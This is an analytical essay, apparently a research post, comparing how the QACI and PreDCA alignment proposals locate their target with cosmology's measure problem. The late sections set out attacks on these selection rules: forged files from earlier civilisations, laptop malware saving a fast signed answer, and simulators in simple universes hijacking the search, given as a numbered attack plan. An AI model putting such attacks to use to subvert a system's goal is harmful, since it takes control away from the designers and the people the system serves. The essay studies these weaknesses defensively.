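A third reader thought the plan would not work until the AI was strongly superintelligent, and wanted a design whose capability people could increase gradually. Orthogonal had answered a similar criticism by pointing out that QACI now scores actions instead of whole worlds. A weaker AI could therefore choose a modest action, such as writing advice for people to read.

Critics also thought Leake's plans were too complicated, because an intelligent adversary can exploit any false assumption in them. Leake said she would love a simpler plan but didn't expect to find one, and that hers was not especially complicated compared with others.

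A perfect search would also be of little use if it found someone with bad values or poor judgement. Some critics asked how QACI would avoid an overconfident user, and one suggested directing the AI to a social process that most people could trust. A defender of the plan was 60 per cent confident that nearly everyone would arrive at similar values if they were rational enough, and would be comfortable with an AI that pursued the idealised values of someone the critics had cited as an example of bad judgement.

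A user who opens the random file and finds a readable question must conclude that they exist only in an AI's calculation. Leake believes that some people, herself included, could accept this and still do the work. She left open what should happen if someone launches a dangerous AI during the imagined week.

### The designs in 2025 and 2026

PreDCA and QACI are still theoretical proposals. Kosoy renamed PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation", and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023) calls it a hypothesised protocol. The wider research programme has continued. ALTER Israel (2025), which had worked with Kosoy's team, reported that the team had become a separate organisation with additional support. Recent papers on learning theory from Kosoy and colleagues include one on programs that may give several answers at once and another on decisions under models that leave some probabilities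 unspecified. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to a January 2026 call for new researchers.

There is less recent work on QACI. In *Orthogonal*, the announcement of the group's founding, Leake called QACI the group's "foremost agenda" and expected significant progress within months to years. Her later comments refine the time weights, but no new location procedure seems to have replaced the 2023 one.

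## Which failures reach a rule that takes the first match

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of cosmology's measure problem with the way these AI designs search for a target. The closest link is Leake's use of the name "boltzmann blobs" for chance matches in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*. Leake hopes that they average out but doesn't estimate how common they would be. The comparison below applies the cosmologists' results to a strict earliest-instance rule and to QACI, and none of the people cited has endorsed it.

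### Late matches

Late Boltzmann brains distort a count because they never stop forming. The leading measures keep them in the minority only if vacua decay faster than they form brains, and nobody knows whether real vacua do. An earliest-instance rule doesn't need this condition, because late brains can't displace a genuine match that has already occurred.

A rule that takes the first match does need the genuine match to exist. An AI that considers many possible universes will include some in which its designers never lived. If such a universe stays warm forever, chance eventually produces a copy of the target, and a strict rule selects that copy just as it would the genuine match. QACI's fading weights reduce this problem. An accidental copy of a file with L random bits typically takes about 2^L tries. If each step of the computation makes at most one try, weighting step n by 1/n² gives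 the copy a weight of no more than about 2^−2L.

### The youngness bias carries over

A rule can favour early matches without always taking the first, by giving each match a weight that falls with time. Page (2010), in *Agnesi Weighting for the Measure Problem of Cosmology*, points out that a factor of 1/(1 + t²) can't make a plain count of observations finite if volume grows exponentially. The weight would have to fall exponentially too, at a rate set by the fastest-expanding vacuum.

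Suppose, as in the derivation for the proper-time cutoff, that pockets form at a rate Ce^{λs} at time s, and that matches arise at a rate f(a) in a pocket of age a. Give a match at time t the weight e^{−μt}. The total weight of the matches at age a is

$$W(a)=f(a)\int_0^\infty Ce^{\lambda s}\,e^{-\mu(s+a)}\,ds=\frac{C}{\mu-\lambda}\,f(a)\,e^{-\mu a}$$

provided that μ is greater than λ. The cutoff multiplies f(a) by e^{−λa}, so this rule has a stronger youngness bias. If μ is λ or less, the integral is infinite and the designer needs a cutoff as well, which brings the factor back to e^{−λa}. No exponential weight therefore has a milder bias than the cutoff alone.

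Strict priority is the limit of large μ, because as μ grows, any match becomes negligible beside an earlier one. Within a single history, a strict rule has the same bias as the cutoff. Suppose the first match arrives at time T. The number of pockets reaching age a at that moment is proportional to e^{λ(T−a)}, so the probability that the match has age a is proportional to f(a)e^{−λa}, for ages up to T. The formula for W(a) seems to imply an infinitely strong bias in this limit because it averages over all possible histories, and when μ is large, the average comes mostly from rare histories in which a match turned up almost at once.

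QACI's weights fall only as the inverse square of n, but n counts steps of computation. A computer that updates one small region per step needs more steps as space grows, so n is roughly proportional to e^{λt}. The weight 1/n² then becomes e^{−2λt}, so μ is 2λ. More generally, a weight of 1/n^p gives a μ of pλ. The total weight is finite only if p is greater than 1, which is equivalent to the condition μ > λ.

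| Rule | Factor that multiplies f(a) |
|---|---|
| Time cutoff, with or without a slowly falling weight | e^{−λa} |
| Weight of e^{−μt}, with μ above λ | e^{−μa} |
| Weight of 1/n² per step of computation | e^{−2λa} |
| Strict priority, in one history | e^{−λa} |

The size of the effect depends on the choice of clock, as it did for cosmologists. If 1/λ is 10^−38 second, the inverse-square weight favours a civilisation that arises one second sooner by a factor of exp(2 × 10^38). If the computation advances in scale-factor time, the same weight raises the cutoff's bias from about 20 per cent per billion years to about 44 per cent.

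Searching only our own pocket would not remove the bias. The pocket is infinite inside, and Bousso and colleagues showed that the outside clock reads later by about ξ/H at ξ curvature radii from the centre, where H is the expansion rate outside. By time T, places of age a therefore extend to about H(T − a) curvature radii. In negatively curved space, volume grows as e^{2ξ}, so the number of matches at age a is proportional to f(a)e^{2H(T−a)}. The exponent of the youngness factor is then 2Ha, compared with 3Ha for the whole multiverse.

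The bias's effect on an AI's goal depends on how the designers describe their target. "The first person to build an AI" could fit someone in almost any habitable pocket, across a wide range of pocket ages. The bias would then select a civilisation that developed extraordinarily fast, and its members might share none of our values.

Suppose the description fixes the target's history, so that only pockets with our stars, our species and our recorded past can match. All the matches then have nearly the same age, though the factor e^{−μa} still favors the slightly earlier ones. With the 10^−38 second timescale, a match that arises a nanosecond sooner gains a factor of exp(10^29). But the gain goes to another version of the same person with practically the same values, so the error is harmless.

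Finding a file in a universe doesn't guarantee that the history it describes happened there. QACI's observation files might include an encyclopedia that gives the age of the universe, but the search checks only that the bits are present, and a fluctuation can produce those bits without the history.

### Accidental matches before the real one

A random string matches a given file of L bits with probability 2^−L. In N independent tries, the expected number of accidental matches is N/2^L, so L must be well above log₂ N to make an accidental match unlikely.

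The observable universe has a present volume of about 8 × 10^184 cubic Planck lengths, and about 8 × 10^60 Planck times have passed since the big bang. One try in each Planck volume at each Planck time gives an N of about 10^246, and log₂ N is 817. With 820 random bits, the expected number of accidents is about 0.14, and every ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. A rough check uses the energy density of empty space, which Khoury and Wong put at about 10^−122 in Planck units. Its inverse square, 10^244, approximates the four-dimensional volume of a horizon-sized region over one expansion time. Using that volume as N would lower log₂ N by only seven.

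This rate of tries is far too high, because a Planck volume is much too small to hold 820 bits and the estimate treats space as if it had always had its present size. If instead each of the roughly 10^90 particles in the visible universe began a new try every 10^−15 second, about 410 bits would be enough. But both estimates assume a single way of reading bits from matter. If the rule accepts 2^k ways, the file needs up to k more bits.

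Exponential growth changes the scale of the problem. If the number of tries grows as e^{λt}, starting from one, accidental matches become likely after a time

$$t\approx\frac{L\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

For a one-gigabyte file, L is 8 billion. With 1/λ at 10^−38 second, t is about 5.5 × 10^−29 second, and a two-gigabyte file only doubles t. The file would need 6 × 10^55 bits to protect a target that appears 13.8 billion years after the start, and the Earth contains about 10^50 atoms.

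| Space that the rule searches | Tries | Random bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observable universe, 10^15 tries per particle per second | 4 × 10^122 | 410 |
| Observable universe, every Planck volume at every Planck time | 10^246 | 820 |
| Space that has grown by 130 e-folds from a single try | e^390 | 560 |
| Space that has grown for 13.8 billion years, with 1/λ at 10^−38 second | exp(4 × 10^55) | 6 × 10^55 |

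A region that inflates this fast has a horizon only about 10^−29 metre away, but the horizon's entropy would allow around 10^12 bits, which is enough for a gigabyte file. Whether a pattern in the fields there counts as a file depends on what the rule accepts as storage. A designer could require something like a computer's memory. That would make accidental matches much rarer, but in a universe that grows this fast it would delay them only briefly.

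In scale-factor time, volume grows by e³ per e-fold, and a gigabyte file is enough for the first 1.8 billion e-folds. That is ample if eternal inflation never happened or began shortly before our pocket formed, but far too little if we live as late as most measures assume. Early-time measures don't settle whether a gigabyte is enough, because Khoury and Wong use "early" to mean only before the mixing time, which is vastly longer than 1.8 billion e-folds. If Khoury's separate prediction that inflation began about 14 billion years ago is right, the file would be safe. Designers of an AI with an earliest-instance rule would thus depend on an unsolved question in cosmology that designers of other kinds of AI can ignore.

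If space was infinite from the start, accidental matches occur somewhere within any interval after time zero, however short the interval and however long the file. If time is continuous, every match has an earlier one, so there is no first match for the rule to select, just as the list 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has no smallest number. The same problem arises in our own pocket if one uses its internal cosmic time, because space is infinite at each moment of that time.

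QACI is less exposed to accidental matches than a strict rule that looks for the bits everywhere. Its reading programs must also work for replacement blobs, so they can't find the file by recognising its contents. Each program has to specify a place or a method of finding one, and it reads a single string from each world-state. Longer programs also get less weight. Specifying one location among 2^k takes about k bits, so a program that does this has a weight of about 2^−k. A larger set of locations contains more accidental matches, but each gets proportionately less weight. Summed over all programs and steps, the accidental matches have a weight of about 2^−L.

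Suppose that the intended file takes k bits to locate and first appears at step n. Its weight is then about 2^−k/n², and it outweighs the accidents if

$$L>k+2\log_2 n$$

For the observable universe at Planck resolution, 2 log₂ n is about 1,630, and a gigabyte file far exceeds that. But n increases as the universe grows, so the file's protection is temporary. It lasts about 900 million e-folds in scale-factor time, or 3 × 10^−29 second using the proper-time figure.

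### How quantum branches cancel the file's length

These calculations treat the file as fixed and estimate how often something else matches it, which is reasonable in a single history. But QACI's formula starts from the beginning of the universe, and Leake and Persson expect its world-states to correspond to separate quantum branches.

Suppose a quantum device generates the L-bit file. It produces every possible file in some branch, and the designers get their actual file in a 2^−L share of the branches. Quantum noise of the same length stored anywhere else also matches that file in a 2^−L share, so length cancels out of the comparison. If a million other places hold such noise and are as easy to describe as the designers' laptop, accidental matches outweigh the intended one by a million to one, whether the file has 820 bits or 8 billion.

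A file distinguishes our world only if our history is more likely to produce it than noise is. If Earth's history produces an 8-billion-bit text in 2^(−2 billion) of the branches, and noise produces it in only 2^(−8 billion), the text favours Earth by a factor of 2^(6 billion). The copy of Wikipedia that Leake suggests is therefore better suited than random bits to the first search, which has to find our world.

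The later search for the question file still has to separate the laptop from other noise that arises soon after the first observation. Other parts of the formula could do this. Given the shared background information, a program has a shorter description if it reads the same laptop as the others. If the second observation contained a copy of the question file, it would also mostly confine the search to branches in which the laptop really produced that file, and any other match would again carry a penalty factor of 2^−L.

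A deterministic generator would avoid the cancellation too, but anyone able to simulate the laptop could then predict the file. The design would also lose the quantum randomness that makes a new question easier to insert.

### Which match is first?

If no signal could travel between two matches, which one comes first can depend on the choice of clock. Suppose region A inflates for 10 units of proper time, at ten e-folds per unit, before it produces a match, and region B inflates for 20 units, at one e-fold per unit. A's match comes first in proper time, but B's comes first in scale-factor time, which counts e-folds, because B has expanded by only 20 e-folds when its match appears and A has expanded by 100.

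Exact ties need a further rule. Guth and Vanchurin had to break similar ties when choosing one pixel as the origin of each microstory. They took the pixels with the smallest time, then the smallest x among those, and then the smallest y and z. This always leaves a single pixel because a microstory is finite. The same rule would also work for matches on a finite lattice, but the winner would depend on which way the x-axis points. In infinite space there might be no smallest x.

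The alternative is to use only causal order and select every match that has no other match in its past. In an eternally inflating universe, though, infinitely many matches can pass this test. If infinitely many pockets never touch and each contains a civilisation that fits the description, no signal connects these civilisations, so none of them can disqualify another. Each pocket then supplies at least one "first" match, provided that only finitely many matches lie in any one match's past. The designer needs a rule for weighting these infinitely many equally good candidates, and such a rule is a measure, so using causal order does not avoid the measure problem.

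QACI orders matches by steps of computation, which puts all the states of one simulated universe in a sequence. But different programs can compute the same physics while updating distant regions in different orders, so the sequence depends on the program as well as the universe.

Distant matches within a single state have no order. Different reading programs find them, and the preference for simple programs determines how the weight is divided among the matches. The total weight is finite even if there are infinitely many matches, so QACI already contains a measure over locations. Its designers stipulated that measure and can't test it, and it depends on the language in which they write the programs.

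PreDCA relies less on global order, because the test Kosoy suggests for identifying the user depends on the AI's own clock and ignores distant pockets. But if identical copies of the AI run in many pockets, each copy has its own nearest person, and the design again needs a way to weight the copies.

### A preference for hasty answers

QACI also takes the first match when it looks for the user's answer. The candidate answers lie only days apart, so cosmic growth hardly matters. The problem is closer to Guth and Vanchurin's time-delay bias, in which a result that arrives sooner gets more weight. QACI's time weights produce a similar bias without the growing population that Guth and Vanchurin's requires.

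For each possible answer, the formula finds where that answer first appears after the question. As a simple approximation, suppose an answer's weight is its probability divided by the square of the delay. A user who has a week to think replies after one day in 2 per cent of possible futures and after seven days in the other 98 per cent.

| Reply | Probability | Divided by the square of the delay in days | Share of the weight |
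|---|---|---|---|
| After one day | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 per cent |
| After seven days | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50 per cent |

Leake and Persson rescale the answers' weights to add up to 1, but this leaves the shares unchanged.

The effect would compound over many weeks. If each of ten weekly replies depended on the last, and every week had these odds, all ten would be unhurried in about 82 per cent of ordinary futures, but only about 0.1 per cent under the time weights. A network in which some users check others' work could repair part of the damage, although the checkers' replies would have the same bias.

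The actual formula may penalize slower answers more than this approximation does. If each world-state is one quantum branch, the states have less weight as branches divide. The formula counts only the heaviest branch containing an answer, so an answer that appears in a million late branches doesn't receive their combined weight. If the typical branch splits into Z equal parts between the first day and the seventh, the slower answer's weight falls by another factor of Z, which could be enormous.

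Reducing the many possible answers to one introduces another distortion. Leake's dialogue selects the answer with the most weight among those that have the right form. Two thoughtful replies of a thousand words will almost never be identical, so their weight is spread over many texts. Short, obvious replies recur word for word and can be selected even if most futures contain something better.

A quick reply can be a good one. The first user might need only an hour to ask for a thousand more weeks of work. But the weights also favour futures in which someone gives up, misreads the question or saves a draft by mistake. If the user always saved the answer at the same moment, the delays would be equal and the bias would disappear, much as the final alarm restores even odds for Guth and Vanchurin's sleeper. But the user would have to keep to the schedule in practically every future, because even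 a rare early reply gets so much extra weight.

### Cosmology has no adversaries

The rate at which Boltzmann brains form depends on temperature, mass and the lifetime of the vacuum, and it stays the same whichever measure physicists adopt. An AI's designers can't assume that their choice of selection rule will leave the candidates unchanged, because an agent who knows the rule can deliberately change what there is to select.

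Under an earliest-instance rule, an attacker needs only one match that comes before the designers' own. The calculations for accidental matches are of little use for estimating this threat, because they assume that nobody is trying to produce a match. An attacker who knows a file's contents can reproduce all 8 billion bits at once.

Causality prevents anyone from copying a file before it exists, but a civilisation that arose before ours could get the same bits in other ways. It could simulate worlds like Earth and store the encyclopedias their inhabitants write, or generate random files until some quantum branch contained the designers' question, as Leake fears. A longer file would not help against such a civilisation, because the file's length cancels.

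The youngness bias would make matters worse, because it favours whoever develops soonest, and a civilisation with a head start has had more time to build the machines that such an attack requires. In cosmology the bias leads to a false prediction about the temperature of the sky, while here it could give control of the AI to the agents best placed to exploit it.

Attackers could also exploit the preference for fast answers. Suppose malicious software on the user's laptop obtains the seed for the signature and saves a valid answer one second after the question appears. If the user's answer takes a week, or 604,800 seconds, an inverse-square weight favours the software's answer by a factor of about 4 × 10^11. The signature would not prevent this, because it must be easy for people to compute, and an intruder with the same equipment could compute it too.

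The designers also cannot rely on these errors to cancel, as Leake hopes accidental errors will. Attackers with a common aim would all score the same actions highly, so adding more attackers would strengthen the error.

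## Which measures supply a better selection rule

An AI's designers need a selection rule that works in universes of any size and against attackers who know the rule. The failures of the earliest-instance rule suggest five demands:

1. The rule gives one answer, or weights with a finite total.
2. It has no youngness bias.
3. Freak matches don't displace the intended one.
4. The result doesn't depend on an arbitrary time variable.
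5. Deliberate fakes don't displace the intended match either.

The selection rules below, and the verdicts on them, are again inferences from the cosmologists' results.

### Ranking by expansion

Scale-factor time orders matches by how much the space around them has expanded since the start. If the starting region was finite, there is normally a first match, and the youngness bias is mild. Space has roughly tripled in volume over the past five billion years. Other things being equal, a civilisation that arose five billion years sooner after its big bang than ours did would therefore be about three times as likely to supply the first match.

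De Simone and colleagues read the clock from the density of an imaginary dust, and it almost stops inside galaxies. A file and a copy made a week later on the same planet would therefore have almost the same time. The clock also reads lower where the dust is denser. If an attacker stored a copy in a part of the galaxy where this dust is twice as dense, the copy's time would be lower than the original's by (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 e-folds. Space takes about 3.3 billion years on average to expand that much, so the rule would clearly select the copy.

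One of De Simone and colleagues' repairs removes the future light cones of points on the cutoff, which suggests a solution. Before comparing clocks, the rule could discard every match that has another match in its causal past. This would remove copies wherever they were stored, and the clock would rank only matches that no signal could connect.

Linde and Noorbala object that β must be zero with incredible precision. This matters less here, because a designer can set it to exactly zero. The choice of clock is still arbitrary, and no observation could show that it was wrong.

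### Searching only the AI's own past

A rule based on the causal patch would search only the places from which a signal could have reached the AI before its launch. Light cones define this region, so its boundary can be drawn without a clock. The rule also excludes every fake made after the launch.

The region contains far fewer random tries than the universe as a whole. Let r₀ be its radius when inflation ended, and let H be the rate at which space was inflating. In units where the speed of light is 1, the radius N e-folds earlier was

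$$r=r_0e^{-N}+\frac{1}{H}\left(1-e^{-N}\right)$$

As we go back in time, r soon settles at 1/H. Each earlier e-fold then adds the same amount of spacetime to the search, so the number of tries grows in proportion to the number of e-folds, N. In the whole universe, the number of tries grows as e^{3N}.

Suppose every e-fold contributed 10^246 tries, the earlier figure for the observable universe at Planck resolution. After 10^100 e-folds, a file of about 1,150 random bits would still be long enough. A search of the whole universe would need a file of about 4 × 10^100 bits.

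This advantage disappears if the path through the multiverse that led to us included a wait for an upward jump in energy. A wait of exp(10^123) e-folds, in line with Khoury and Wong's estimate of how rare such jumps are, would take more than 10^123 bits to specify.

The causal diamond avoids this because it also has a lower boundary. As Linde and Noorbala define it, the diamond begins where the observer's path crosses reheating, the moment when inflation's energy turns into hot matter. If an AI's search also began there, it would leave out everything before our own big bang, and 820 bits would be enough.

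In cosmology, the patch measure depends on the choice of starting vacuum. The selection rule works backwards from the AI, so it depends instead on which AI the designers mean. Copies of the AI may exist in many pocket universes, so the design needs to assign them weights. Attackers who can't insert a file into the real AI's past can still simulate another copy of the AI and give it any past they choose.

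Freak copies of the AI are less of a problem. If a fluctuation assembles only a computer running the AI, there is no user in its past, so the search finds nothing.

### Starting the clock at a local event

The stationary measure gives each process its own clock. Linde and Noorbala illustrate the reason with star formation, which begins at exponentially different scale factors in different parts of the universe. They would compare regions by starting the clock in each one when its stars begin to form.

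Counting matches in this way removes the youngness bias, but taking the first match in this way makes the bias extreme. Suppose each pocket's clock starts at its own big bang, and let F(a) be the chance that a pocket produces a match before age a. With M independent pockets, the chance that none of them does so is

$$(1-F(a))^M\approx e^{-M F(a)}$$

This chance approaches zero as M grows, however small F(a) is. So in an eternally inflating universe, some pocket produces a match almost immediately after its big bang, and that match is almost certainly a fluctuation.

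A local clock is useful only once the designer has picked out a single event to start it. Suppose the search then covers everything that a signal from that event could reach within a time T. As long as expansion is negligible, the volume of spacetime to search is

$$\int_0^T\frac{4\pi}{3}t^3\,dt=\frac{\pi}{3}T^4$$

For a week this is about 10^196 in Planck units, so a file needs only about 650 random bits. Doubling the search time adds four bits. By contrast, a search from the beginning of an exponentially growing universe needs a file whose length is proportional to the time.

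At the more realistic rate of 10^15 tries per particle per second, the week's search needs about 260 bits, compared with 410 for the observable universe. Nearly all the particles within a light-week of the Earth are in the Sun.

QACI searches locally once it has found the first observation file. Leake also has later users inherit the question's location, because errors might accumulate if each call searched for it again. If each search had a 1 per cent chance of error, a hundred independent searches would include at least one error 63 per cent of the time.

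The local search still depends on the rule having found the first event, and finding it means searching the whole universe. Leake considered making that search easier by favouring background information that also simplifies the observation files. She rejected the idea because a program could then return the files as constants without finding them in the world.

Requiring a second file nearby helps exclude accidents, since a fluctuation that reproduces one file is unlikely to reproduce the other beside it. An attacker could still copy both.

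### Weights that fade with time

A designer who can't identify a starting event could keep every match and give later ones less weight. Leake's weight of 1/n² is a simple example, and its effect depends on what n counts.

If n is physical time, the weights fail because, as Page pointed out, they decrease too slowly to offset exponential growth. In scale-factor time, the matches at 100 e-folds outweigh those at one e-fold by a factor of about 10^125. A higher power of t only delays the problem.

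If n counts steps of computation, which grow as e^{λt}, the total is finite, but the youngness bias returns with twice the exponent it has under a time cutoff.

Weights that fall more slowly can't remove the bias. Let w(n) be any weight per step with a finite total, and suppose that pockets form at a rate proportional to e^{λs} at time s. A match at age a then appears at step n = e^{λ(s+a)}. Adding up the matches at age a over all pockets gives

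$$W(a)\;\propto\; f(a)\,e^{-\lambda a}\sum_{n\ge e^{\lambda a}}w(n)$$

The sum can only shrink as a increases, so the bias is always at least as strong as the cutoff's e^{−λa}. With weights of 1/n², the sum contributes another factor of e^{−λa}. With weights of 1/(n ln²n), whose total is barely finite, it contributes a factor of 1/(λa). Page's fading weights take the form 1/(n ln²n) in an eternally inflating universe, because they divide by the volume of space as well as by t².

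Counting steps also makes the weights depend on details that nobody inside the universe could notice. In one of Leake's thought experiments, a computer pauses a simulation to calculate a digit of pi. It then runs the simulation at full speed or a trillion times slower, depending on the digit. Under an inverse-square weight, the slowdown could reduce the weight of later events by a factor of up to 10^24.

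Khoury and Wong's early-time approach avoids the choice of clock by weighting the routes between vacua. It gives some kinds of pocket more weight than others but doesn't distinguish between matches inside a pocket, so a designer would have to combine it with another rule. It also depends on an assumption about the starting vacua.

### Weighting by description length

The bias in the formula for W(a) arises because each match's weight depends on its position in one global sequence. A rule could instead give more weight to matches that are easier to describe, as a theory called UDASSA does for observers. The name combines the universal distribution, which is Solomonoff's prior, with the "absolute self-selection assumption", under which you treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments.

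According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the theory's history, Wei Dai first proposed it on an email list, and Paul Christiano later reinvented it. Hal Finney described it in *UD + ASSA* (2005) and in *Summary of UDASSA*. Finney suspected that most of an observer's weight comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer inside it. If the parts have lengths of A and B bits, the program contributes

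$$2^{-(A+B)}$$

and the observer's weight is the sum over all such programs. The total over all observers is finite, even if there are infinitely many of them. Exact copies count separately, so making more copies increases the weight of an experience.

A designer could use the same weights for a target. Finney wrote that time "does not play a significant role" in the theory, which is how it avoids the youngness bias. The second part of the program can name a pocket and then count from that pocket's big bang. Stating an age of 13.8 billion years to the nearest second takes about 59 bits. With a single global sequence and 1/λ at 10^−38 second, the same age would add about 6 × 10^55 bits to the position.

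These weights differ most from Leake's inverse square for large round numbers. Step 10^100 gets a weight of 10^−200 under the inverse square, but a program of about 60 bits can write that number, which gives it a weight of about 10^−18. A typical number of similar size needs a program of at least 330 bits, so its weight is about 10^−100.

Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, suggested that description length also explains why we aren't Boltzmann brains. A program can find a freak copy of a b-bit pattern in two ways:

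- It can contain the pattern and search for it. If the pattern has no shorter description, this takes at least b bits.
- It can specify a place without knowing what is there. The chance that the place contains the pattern is about 2^−b.

Freak copies therefore get a total weight of roughly 2^−b, even if there are infinitely many. The intended match outweighs them if its universe and address take fewer than b bits to describe. That description must include any quantum accidents that distinguish our history from others. Using a longer file therefore doesn't help if the file is quantum noise, for the same reason as in QACI, but it does help if the file is an encyclopedia.

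### What an address costs

Specifying one of N equally accessible places takes about log₂ N bits, or 817 bits for the observable universe at Planck resolution. Specifying a quantum branch can take far more. One reader of Christiano's post compared the worst case to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book, where a book's location is as long as the book itself.

The same reader doubted that a universe and an address within it are always the shortest description of a mind. For instance, the thoughts of Socrates may not contain enough information to make general relativity worth including in the description. This doubt matters less for an AI's target, because the designer can require programs to have these two parts.

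Landmarks can shorten an address, so someone near an easily described object, such as a supermassive black hole, could get extra weight. Each bit saved doubles the weight, so an attacker could build a conspicuous object and store a fake beside it. A larger memory can also shorten the address. If the fake's memory had 10^30 times the volume of the original's, its coordinates could be about 100 bits shorter.

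In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an example of how strange such weights can be. Identical people wake up in numbered rooms, and each extra binary digit in a room's number divides its occupant's weight by three. The person in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of the person in room 10 (1010 in binary), although nothing else distinguishes them. Carlsmith also argued that we don't know which ways of finding an observer are the shortest, so the theory's implications are mostly guesswork.

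The weights also depend on the programming language. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that, for any finite list of hypotheses, every prior that gives each a positive probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. For example, a designer who wants a hypothesis to have a probability of one half could give it a one-bit code. Weighting by description length therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of clock with an arbitrary choice of language. Sterkenburg also criticises the claim that Solomonoff's approach provides a foundation for preferring simple hypotheses.

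Dai eventually gave up UDASSA in favour of a theory of decision-making. In a 2007 discussion, *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai called it flawed but useful as a stepping stone. A message in the same discussion warned that an AI programmed with it could not accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever evidence it saw.

### Agents inside short programs

Attackers have another opportunity because a short program can generate a universe that contains intelligent life. Christiano first made this argument about prediction, and Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) developed it. Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so the shortest program that predicts what a person will type might simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Those inhabitants could make many correct predictions, then change one at an important moment to influence whoever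 relied on it.

Xu estimates that specifying the Game of Life, together with a starting pattern that leads to intelligence and a method of reading the output, might take only 16 bytes, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. The inhabitants could also concentrate on worlds that use a programming language favourable to them. If between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use such a language, this is equivalent to saving another 20 to 30 bits. Targeting only the most important one in a thousand decisions saves about 10 more.

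Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Dai between a real planet and a simulation of it. For simplicity, Dai assumes that both universes have the same laws. The two descriptions then have these lengths:

| | Laws | Starting state | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real planet | K(P) | K(start of our universe, given P) | K(the planet) |
| Simulated planet | K(P) | K(start of the simulators' universe, given P) | K(the simulation) |

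The simulators' plans and technology add nothing to the length because they develop from the starting state. If the other terms are similar too, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, so a trillion simulations together have about a trillion times its weight.

Xu and Wyeth discuss prediction, so applying their argument to a target search is a further inference. The attack might go like this:

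1. Intelligent life evolves in a universe with a short program.
2. Its scientists simulate other universes and look for AI designers who plan to weight matches by description length.
3. They copy the designers' file to a place in their own universe with a short address.
4. Beside it they put whatever the search looks for next, such as a signed answer that serves their own aims.

Some objections to the original argument are weaker against this version. For example, critics have pointed out that the inhabitants can't observe which part of their universe the program reads as its output, so they don't know what to change. But a target search accepts the file wherever a short program can find it, so attackers can put copies in several likely places.

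Another objection is that false predictions reduce a program's weight. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that this limits a predictor's total excess error to roughly the length, in bits, of the best honest program. But an AI that chooses its target only once may never make an observation that leads it to correct the choice.

The attackers also need enough computing power to simulate other worlds in detail and a reason to care what happens there. And they have to evolve early enough for their position in time to have a short description. Wyeth attributes this last objection to Abram Demski. Xu answers that some large numbers are short to write, so attackers could wait for a step such as 10^100.

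*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another difficulty, which is that the attackers must understand the prior well enough to control it while using less computing power than the prior requires. One reply in the discussion is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

QACI's time weights may help against attackers who have to evolve first, since they arrive late in their own universe, but the weights also penalise us. Another commenter on Wyeth's post called our universe "insanely compute inefficient". At the same resolution, an Earth-sized volume takes about 3 × 10^59 times fewer steps to compute than the observable universe. A compact universe that reproduced only the Earth could therefore gain a factor of about 10^119 under an inverse-square weight, equivalent to shortening its program by almost 400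 bits. The steps needed for the attackers to evolve would reduce this gain.

Wyeth guesses that the universal distribution probably isn't malign in practice. That doesn't settle whether a target search would be safe, because such a search gives attackers more places to act and less risk of correction. The answer depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can yet write.

### The rules compared

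| Rule | One answer or finite weights? | Youngness bias | Freak matches | Time variable | Deliberate fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least expansion, after discarding copies | Usually one, if the starting region is finite | Mild | A gigabyte file is enough for 1.8 billion e-folds | Scale-factor time, by stipulation | Excludes copies of the original, but not independent fakes made elsewhere |
| The AI's own causal past, from reheating to launch | Finite region, but copies of the AI need weights | None, unless those weights restore it | 820 random bits are enough | None for the boundary | Excludes fakes made after launch, but not simulated AIs |
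| First match after a known local event | One, apart from ties | None in the local search | About 650 random bits are enough for a week | A local clock | Fails if attackers can fake the event |
| 1/t² in physical time | Infinite total | At least the cutoff's, once a cutoff makes the total finite | Late matches dominate | Arbitrary | Late fakes dominate |
| 1/n² per computation step | Finite total | Twice the cutoff's exponent | A gigabyte file is enough for about 900 million e-folds | Depends on the program | Late fakes lose weight, but early civilisations gain |
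| Early-time weights for vacua | Finite for kinds of vacuum, given a starting state | Depends on the rule used inside pockets | Depends on the rule used inside pockets | None in Khoury and Wong's version | No specific protection |
| Description length | Finite total | Negligible | Total weight of about 2^−b | None, but the language is arbitrary | Open to landmarks, mass copying and agents in simple universes |
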